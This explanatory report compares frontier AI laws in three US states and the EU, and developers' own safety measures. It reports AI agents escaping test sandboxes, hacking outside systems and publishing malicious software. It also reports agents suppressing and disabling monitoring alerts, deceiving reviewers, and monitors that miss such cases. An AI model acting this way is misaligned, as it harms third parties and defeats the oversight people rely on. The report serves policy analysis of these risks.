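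Illinois relies on audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier safety, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must provide all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though it can insist that auditors read them on its premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

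The auditor's main task is to determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the act on frameworks and transparency. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls and recommends ways to improve compliance. The audit should catch a developer that connects a model to the internet after promising not to, but the act does not require the auditor to object if the framework did not include that promise. Incident reporting falls under a different part of the act, so the audit does not directly check whether the developer has reported everything it should have.

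The first Illinois audits also cannot fall due until 19 months after legislators voted for them. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow about 27-fold in that time, or nearly sevenfold if they double every seven months. The audit duty may still work well after that growth, because it is not tied to a particular technique, but nobody will have tested it on the systems that existed when it passed.

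### What counts as an incident

The three statutes use the same words to define a critical safety incident, which can be any of four events. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to produce it does not count.

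If nobody was hurt and the damage was not enormous, an AI agent could break into another company's servers and copy confidential data without meeting any of the first three. This is roughly why the attack on Hugging Face fell below California's threshold. New York and Illinois legislators had already copied the definition by then, so their faster deadlines, including a 72-hour limit, would not have helped because nobody would have been obliged to report the attack.

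The deception limb is the only one that can apply before anyone suffers harm, and it may be the most useful. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That comes fairly close to the definition, but it qualifies only if the agents used deception and their conduct made a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion materially more likely. The developer makes that judgement first, and if it decides not to report, the state may never learn that there was a judgement to review.

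Requiring reports of every odd action by every agent would overwhelm a small state office. A workable rule might require reports of any unauthorised access to an outside computer, whether or not it caused harm. This would be close to the amendment OpenAI has proposed for monitoring during training and evaluation, but would add a duty to report.

### Keeping the laws current

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether the test is simple, whether a company can tell before training if the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria favour thresholds like compute and revenue over direct measures of capability, which nobody knows until after training. The department can recommend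 changes, but only the legislature can enact them.

The department's annual review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, the 50-casualty and $1 billion limits, the reporting deadline or the ten framework topics, so it leaves out the part of SB 53 that has already proved inadequate. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report that covers only critical incidents. The report is therefore unlikely to include the near misses that would show the threshold to be too high.

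New York has the best tool of the three. Its new office can make rules to implement the act and may consider extra reporting requirements where they would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to ask for reports of break-ins that hurt nobody, although a developer might argue in court that the office was in effect rewriting the legislature's definition. The office must also recommend changes to any part of the act in an annual report starting in 2028. Illinois's agency has a similar duty starting in 2029, but no general power to make rules.

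Developers can revise their frameworks at any time and must review them at least once a year. They must also explain how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practice, so a better standard can change what a framework must discuss without a new law. It is sensible that the people who know most about the controls can revise the frameworks fastest. But the state can correct a weak framework only through slower channels, and California's agencies cannot do it by regulation.

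### California's suit against OpenAI

The most important enforcement action so far is California's suit over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200) and public nuisance (Civil Code section 3494), but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could in principle still support the claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones.

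By suing under older laws rather than SB 53, California is seeking smaller penalties. It is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, while a violation of SB 53 can bring a fine of $1 million. If a court counted 80 incidents once each against the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company, the total would be $400,000. But the older laws let the attorney general ask a judge to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties when a developer breaks its duties. The state can still use the older laws because SB 53 does not replace duties under other laws.

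California alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models while training and testing them, then ran these models in an environment it had reason to know was flawed. The state says OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, agents also attacked software repositories, websites, foreign government databases and OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they obtained administrator-level access. The state also claims that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments.

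OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the number was higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The state says that it has not received details of all the incidents, and that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. It also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

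OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The company also says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. Its complaint that the state has singled it out has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their models. But the complaint is weaker as a defence, because a danger that every major laboratory had identified was, if anything, easier to foresee.

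The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated his charges in a newsletter on 22 November. The claims remain allegations, and the court may take a long time to decide them. Even so, the case suggests that a disclosure law might help indirectly, because a state needs specific public statements to compare with a company's conduct if it wants to prove that the company misled the public. Published frameworks should supply more of those statements. The case also shows the limits of the reporting duty, since California had to open an investigation to learn of the 80 incidents, which might have been reported one at a time under a lower threshold.

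A state may be reluctant to enforce its law against companies that support its budget. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a later attorney general might hesitate. Other states can partly offset this risk by acting themselves. Fifteen of them jointly demanded answers from OpenAI after the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Pennsylvania joined even though it is not one of the three states with a frontier AI statute.

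### Floor or ceiling

A regulatory floor is a legal minimum that developers must meet and may exceed. In Washington, the dispute is over whether a federal standard should be a floor that states can add to or a ceiling that pre-empts (overrides) stricter state laws. In December 2025, California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected to the Federal Communications Commission's suggestion that it might override state AI laws (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

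The argument for a ceiling is that a developer trains one model for the whole country and should not have to satisfy 50 legislatures. So far the burden looks modest, because the three states use the same thresholds, incident definition and ten topics. A developer that wrote a detailed framework, reported within 72 hours and commissioned an annual audit would meet most of the main duties in all three. The argument will get stronger if more states pass their own laws, or if New York's new office makes rules that the other states do not share.

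States also seek uniform rules within their own borders. California's SB 53 overrides new city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Each law also lets federal rules replace some or all of its own. In California and New York, a developer could satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, though it would still have to send New York a copy of each report. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if the federal rules required independent audits at least equivalent to those in the act. Arrangements like these could remove a good deal of duplication without federal pre-emption.

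Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a federal package that would pre-empt state law for three years. A time limit is better than permanent pre-emption because Congress would have to return to the subject or let the states regulate again. But three years is a long time in this field. Time horizons would grow about 500-fold if they doubled every four months, and 35-fold if they doubled every seven. If the package took effect in early 2027 and covered audit requirements, it would also block Illinois's audits before the first one took place.

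Much depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. The companies' agreement with the White House is not binding, so it could not replace them. A federal law with stronger duties might well be worth the loss of state experiments. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would require large developers to hire federally licensed verifiers. That could go beyond Illinois's audits if the verifiers judged whether a developer's precautions were good enough. But if Congress replaced the state laws with another duty to publish a framework, the country would gain uniform rules but lose the states' ability to fix a shared mistake.

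Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, takes the opposite approach. Its plan would set federal standards that could not later be weakened, and would let states go further. The limit on weakening standards would guard against a later administration or lobbying campaign. Letting states go further would allow one of them to lower a reporting threshold while Congress is busy or deadlocked. However, developers would face more variation between state rules, and states could still copy one another's mistakes, as they did with the definition of an incident.

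A ratchet also requires a way to judge whether a new rule is weaker than the old one. This is easy for a reporting deadline, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days, but much harder for technical controls. Replacing human review of a small sample of agent runs with automated monitoring of every run might improve oversight or weaken it, depending on what the monitor misses. Even a change to a simple threshold can be hard to judge. Raising the 10^26 line because ordinary models had begun to cross it would look like a weakening because the law would cover fewer models, but it might be a reasonable update. Under ARI's approach, an agency or a court would need the technical competence to decide such cases and the power to retire a standard that is no longer useful.

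## Broad duties in law, detail in a code: the European Union

The European Union has an agency with several powers that the American states lack. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), can demand documents from developers, test their models, order changes and impose fines. The law it enforces on frontier models is short and general. Most of the detail comes from a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code in nine months, and the EU can revise it without amending the law.

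### From the law to the company's own rules

The AI Act's frontier duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could do widespread harm, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 55, reproduced in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires the developer to evaluate such a model with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties are mostly principles and don't specify how much testing or security is enough.

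Training compute mainly determines which models the duties cover. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The Act has no revenue test, so a well-funded start-up with few sales would have to comply once it put its model on the European market, even though it would escape the main American duties.

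The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into a procedure. A developer first writes a safety framework. For each model, it then identifies the risks, which must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding.

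Suppose a developer defines a risk tier for models that can break into a well-defended server unaided. Its framework must describe the safeguards that tier would require and estimate when one of the developer's models will reach it. When the developer assesses a model, it must leave a safety margin in case its tests understate what the model can do. It then sends the AI Office a Model Report with its reasoning, test results and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation.

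The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, but it has to justify the decision to a regulator. This requirement goes well beyond SB 53's duty to describe an approach. It is looser than Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, in which an agency had to approve a company's rules in advance. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its adoption and can object only afterwards.

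The code's reporting rules also cover more incidents than the American ones. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Both deadlines apply even if the incident causes fewer than 50 casualties and less than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell below California's threshold, but it fits the description of a serious cybersecurity breach fairly well.

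### Who wrote the code, and who signed it

The Commission appointed chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. One vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, had co-written the 2024 case for starting with principles, and another, Marta Ziosi, later worked on the Carnegie report on the American state laws. The drafters took comments from developers, civil society and outside experts over several rounds. The Commission also offered workshops to developers and member states, and the chairs planned others for civil society and for companies that build on the models.

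Developers could therefore influence the code without having the final say on its wording. This partly answers Hadfield and Clark's worry about industry control of standards, and anyone can read the code for free. But the people who wrote it were unelected, and they left the most political question, how much risk to accept, largely to each developer.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

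Signing the code gives a developer a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Meta, which did not sign, therefore has to persuade the AI Office that its own method is good enough. But the code specifies that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance, so OpenAI, which did sign, could in principle follow every measure and still be fined.

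### Could a developer avoid outside testing?

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code requires qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate a model for systemic risk unless the model is comparably safe to one the developer has already dealt with, or the developer cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The developer must give outside evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer that uses no outside evaluators must explain why in its Model Report.

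The exception for comparably safe models spares companies from repeating all their safety work when there is little point. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker gives the example of a company that releases three models of different sizes at once, has shown that the strongest is safe, and gives the others similar safeguards.

A developer can use this exception only if it doesn't foresee the new model causing harm in a materially different way. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must not know of any other difference that would materially raise it. A model much more capable than its predecessors should fail the benchmark condition.

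A developer could get further by moving in small steps, using model A as the reference for model B and then B as the reference for C, provided it had put B through its own full assessment and sent the AI Office the report. The definition of a reference model does not require outsiders ever to have tested it. Models released before the code came out can also serve as references, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. If each release scored 5 per cent higher than the last and the developer called each increase minor, the tenth would score 63 per cent above the original. The AI Office could object to the cumulative increase if it noticed it.

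Benchmarks may also miss important changes. For example, OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations did not capture its long-running model's persistence in getting round restrictions. The code calls for developers to compare models' tendencies as well as their capabilities, but they can't account for differences they haven't found.

The exception for developers that search for a qualified outside assessor and fail to find one seems reasonable, because there are few such assessors. But a developer could abuse it by starting its search late or offering terms nobody would accept. The AI Office could challenge such a search as unreasonable, though possibly only after the model's release. The Office can also let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. The interim version must cover whether outsiders influenced the decision to release the model, but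 the developer can wait until the full report to justify using no outside assessors.

The simplest way to avoid outside testing is to keep the model in-house. The code requires a full assessment, including external evaluation, before a model goes on the market. During development, it requires lighter evaluations that don't have to meet the same standards. A developer could apparently use a powerful model internally for months without any outside evaluation. Models can misbehave in internal use, as OpenAI's long-running agents did during a limited internal release.

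Once a model is on sale, the code also requires its developer to offer an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, again with an exception for comparably safe models. This access helps find faults that the first tests missed, but it comes too late to prevent harm during development.

### How each layer changes

The EU can update some of its rules faster than others. The table below refers to delegated acts, which are measures the Commission adopts under powers the law gives it, without a new legislative process.

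| What changes | Who changes it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report | The developer | Normally every six months for its most capable models, and sooner if the safety case weakens |
| Safety framework | The developer | Reviewed at least yearly, and sooner if its adequacy is in doubt |
| Code of Practice | The Commission, with experts and other interested parties | Every two years, if it follows the drafters' advice |
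| Compute threshold | The Commission, by delegated act | When the Commission chooses |
| Duties in the Act | The European Parliament and national governments | When they pass an amendment |

The phrase "state of the art" is meant to keep the duties current between revisions. Samwald and colleagues define it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond the best practice that developers already accept. If one company shows that monitoring a whole agent run catches attacks that checking single actions misses, competitors that still check single actions may fall short of their duties even though the text hasn't changed. But somebody has to decide when a new method has become the state of the art, and developers using older methods will argue that it hasn't. The phrase also offers little protection against dangers for which nobody has a good method.

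The Model Report is more precise, since the developer must list in it the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for the model's safety would no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for audit findings, except that the findings would lapse automatically. If one of the listed conditions occurs, the developer instead has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report. If it deliberately changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before putting the change on the market.

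The code's drafters were less confident about the layers that the Commission controls. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers and warn that the compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier. The Commission can raise the threshold by delegated act, whereas California's agencies can only recommend a change to the state's threshold.

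The same statement recommends reviewing the code regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. That schedule may be tolerable for the code's general procedure, since developers have to revise their own frameworks and reports more often. It would be too slow to fix a loophole such as the chain of comparably safe models, unless the Commission treated the loophole as an emergency or dealt with it in guidance.

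### The standards that came late

The AI Act leaves much of the detail on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to harmonised standards. In 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver these standards by April 2025. The two bodies were still working on them in November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because companies had no standards to follow. The resulting amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, set new dates for these duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports those dates.

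| | Planned date | Actual or revised date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | 30 April 2025 | Unfinished in November 2025 | At least six months |
| Duties for most high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 weeks |
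| Enforcement against developers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |

Time horizons could grow fivefold to 16-fold during a 16-month delay. But the delay is only indirect evidence about frontier AI. High-risk standards have to suit many kinds of product and user, while the code's safety chapter applies to a handful of companies. Lawmakers also wanted to reduce the burden on business, so slow agreement among engineers doesn't fully explain the delay. The frontier duties stayed on schedule even though the code arrived late.

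The delay shows the risk of making a legal duty wait until a standard is ready. This risk could become more relevant to frontier models, because the Act also lets their developers use harmonised standards as evidence of compliance. If developers eventually move from the code to such standards, the details of their duties may become harder to update.

### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, although The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025) notes that supervision of models released before August 2025 starts a year later. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The Commission can also order a model off the market,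 so its sanctions reach much higher up Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid than those in the American state laws.

So far the Office has kept to its milder powers. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

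OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about break-ins by their models before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October, Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's (2026) account of that report in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

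*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes how, by November, the Commission had asked the two companies for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. California has struggled to get similar details from OpenAI. But as of early December, there is no public sign that the Office has run its own evaluation of a model, opened a formal proceeding or fined anyone under the frontier rules.

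The companies may argue that the Act did not apply. Constantin reports that some lawyers read its research exemption as covering models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agrees that the Office won't apply the rules during testing, but says they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

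This interpretation would let the Office act, but it seems to leave the developer with no enforceable duty to contain a model until containment has failed. The Office might find it easier to punish a late incident report than a badly built test environment. Article 55 does mention risks from a model's development, and the code's signatories accept that their risk management starts before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

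The Office may also lack staff. In July 2025, the code's drafters called for 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. With 5 to 15 developers to supervise, a unit of 100 would have about seven to 20 people for each. Even if each developer had only one leading model, the unit would receive roughly 10 to 30 updated Model Reports a year, on top of reports on new models and incidents. How close the unit is to that size is unclear. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser now support the Office, but part-time advice can't replace engineers who check evaluations every day.

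The procedure for fines was unfinished in October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Office five years to impose a fine. Various investigative steps could restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A fine imposed five years later can still deter companies, but the Office will need its quicker powers to get a control fixed while people are still using the model.

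### Too heavy or too weak?

Google signed the code while warning that the regulation could stifle innovation. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. Its complaint about uncertainty was reasonable, given the dispute over models in testing. The general complaint about cost is less convincing for the largest developers, which already write frameworks and test their models. The code also lets smaller companies simplify some of the work and any developer replace a listed security measure with one that achieves the same goal. The burden would be harder to defend if the compute threshold came to cover hundreds of models behind the frontier.

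Critics on the other side can point to the drafting history. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the first draft promised "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", while the final version has its two exceptions. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already dropped numerical performance indicators. Fixed numbers might have gone out of date, but an official can check a number more easily than whether a safeguard is "appropriate". The third draft also had 16 commitments on systemic risk where the final code has ten, but that reduction proves little because drafters can merge commitments without losing anything.

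Enforcement may matter more than either complaint. Soares describes a letter from researchers and civil-society groups urging the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve", at a time when President Trump was accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Uuk summarises an open letter whose signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about matters such as training compute and evaluation results, because the strictest duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The Office can already evaluate a model itself when the information it receives is insufficient, and it has reportedly found the first documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient.

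## What developers can do faster than anyone else, and where they fail

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems three times during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was told to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target machine and that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet.

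Anthropic had found these cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a batch, and a fourth case turned up in August while staff were assembling transcripts for METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found no other case as serious.

Only the developer could have run this search, because nobody else has the transcripts. The computing bill would also put off most outsiders. In October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on a similar review of about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. But Anthropic found its fourth case while preparing to show its records to people outside the company, so outside scrutiny seems to have helped even before METR reported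 anything.

### Repairing a model

A developer also has access to the model at every stage of its training and to the people who trained it. Anthropic used both to investigate its worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Researchers restarted the model from different points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also searched the training data and found no single cause, but adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced the model's tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence.

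In a replica of the test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. That is a large improvement within months, but 30 per cent is still alarming. Anthropic also doesn't know how well a simulation predicts behaviour on the real internet.

In the same account, the company admits that its pre-release audit gave no warning of misalignment this severe. In July it had said that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, but it later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It also admits that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

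Information can also fail to reach the people in a company who need it. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who led the response to an incident in July did not see the significance of this.

Developers can stop work faster than anyone can order them to. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) for several weeks. OpenAI paused some training in August after the attack on Hugging Face, and paused more in September after an agent in training got past an internet filter. A court would have needed much longer to impose any of these pauses. But the companies also decided the scope of each pause and the conditions for ending it.

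### Automating the repairs

Developers may soon make some of these repairs much faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme.

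For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any score. A monitor then checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. If the method passed, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor, received a score from a separate evaluator, and tried again.

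The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40 to 85 per cent would therefore have closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75 per cent of the gap. Agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this percentage across three to five benchmarks. Because the geometric mean multiplies the percentages together, a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. Methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions were excluded.

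According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The best method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is uneven and not a direct contest. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. The agents were still far cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

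Anyone with a few processors could repeat this part of the study, because the target models are open and the code is public. A second experiment needed a developer, because Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The best set had only about 2,400 examples.

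Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure. The paper instead compares it with two published training pipelines, which used about 125 and 580 times as much data. Outsiders can check those two figures but not the 15,000, since Anthropic's procedure is private. Both comparisons overstate the agent's efficiency, because full alignment training has to address much more than the ten failures in this test.

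The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. Another copy of Opus 4.8, acting as a monitor, caught the cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to hide could do more damage.

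A more basic limit is that the agents needed a benchmark for every failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that much of alignment research consists of vaguer tasks that people find hard to supervise. Automated research on such tasks could produce a convincing case that a model is safe, containing an error that neither humans nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution, which is roughly what Mythos 5 faced. If someone had thought to write such a test, five agents could probably have improved the model's score on it within days.

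### From a test result to a decision

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, used if-then commitments to set out in advance what the company would do if tests showed that a model had a dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The company had to have matching safeguards in place for each such capability. For biological weapons, these included filters on users' questions and the model's answers, and better protection against theft of the model. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause development and deployment.

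This leaves less to argue about in the week of a launch, when developers have the most to lose from a delay. It also gives engineers a deadline. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better filters for chemical and biological risks, which it switched on in May 2025.

The weakness was that Anthropic couldn't easily tell whether the "if" condition had been met. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, because a model can know a good deal of biology without being much use to a terrorist in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. In the meantime, it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

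When a test result is unclear, someone has to interpret it, and most of their colleagues will want the model to launch. Large companies in other industries deal with this partly through internal audit. Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) recommends a team independent of senior management that reports to the board of directors. Such a team might check that engineers ran every test the framework calls for, that the results reached whoever approved the launch, and that the safeguards were working at launch. Without one, the board hears about risk mainly from the executives responsible for both the risk and the revenue.

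Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic has an officer who oversees compliance, an anonymous channel for staff and a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. Staff with regular clearance can also read the unredacted risk reports. This check is easy to run and probably underrated, because hundreds of informed colleagues are hard to mislead. Six technology companies also promised internal controls, among other things, in the White House Accord in September.

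Internal auditors can catch a company breaking its framework. They are less useful when the framework is too weak, and they can't stop the company from rewriting it.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic rewrote its framework on 24 February 2026. It had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version drops that language and the promise to pause that it implied. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Several of the more demanding measures, including protection against theft of a model by a hostile state, have moved to the second list.

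Anthropic gives three reasons: test results had been too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". On this view, a careful company that stops only hands the lead to a less careful one. Williams and Freund add that the old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive response.

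Competition is a real problem, but any developer can use it to justify almost anything by pointing to the others. When Anthropic makes this argument, it also assumes that its presence at the frontier makes the industry safer, which is hard to test and which Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing.

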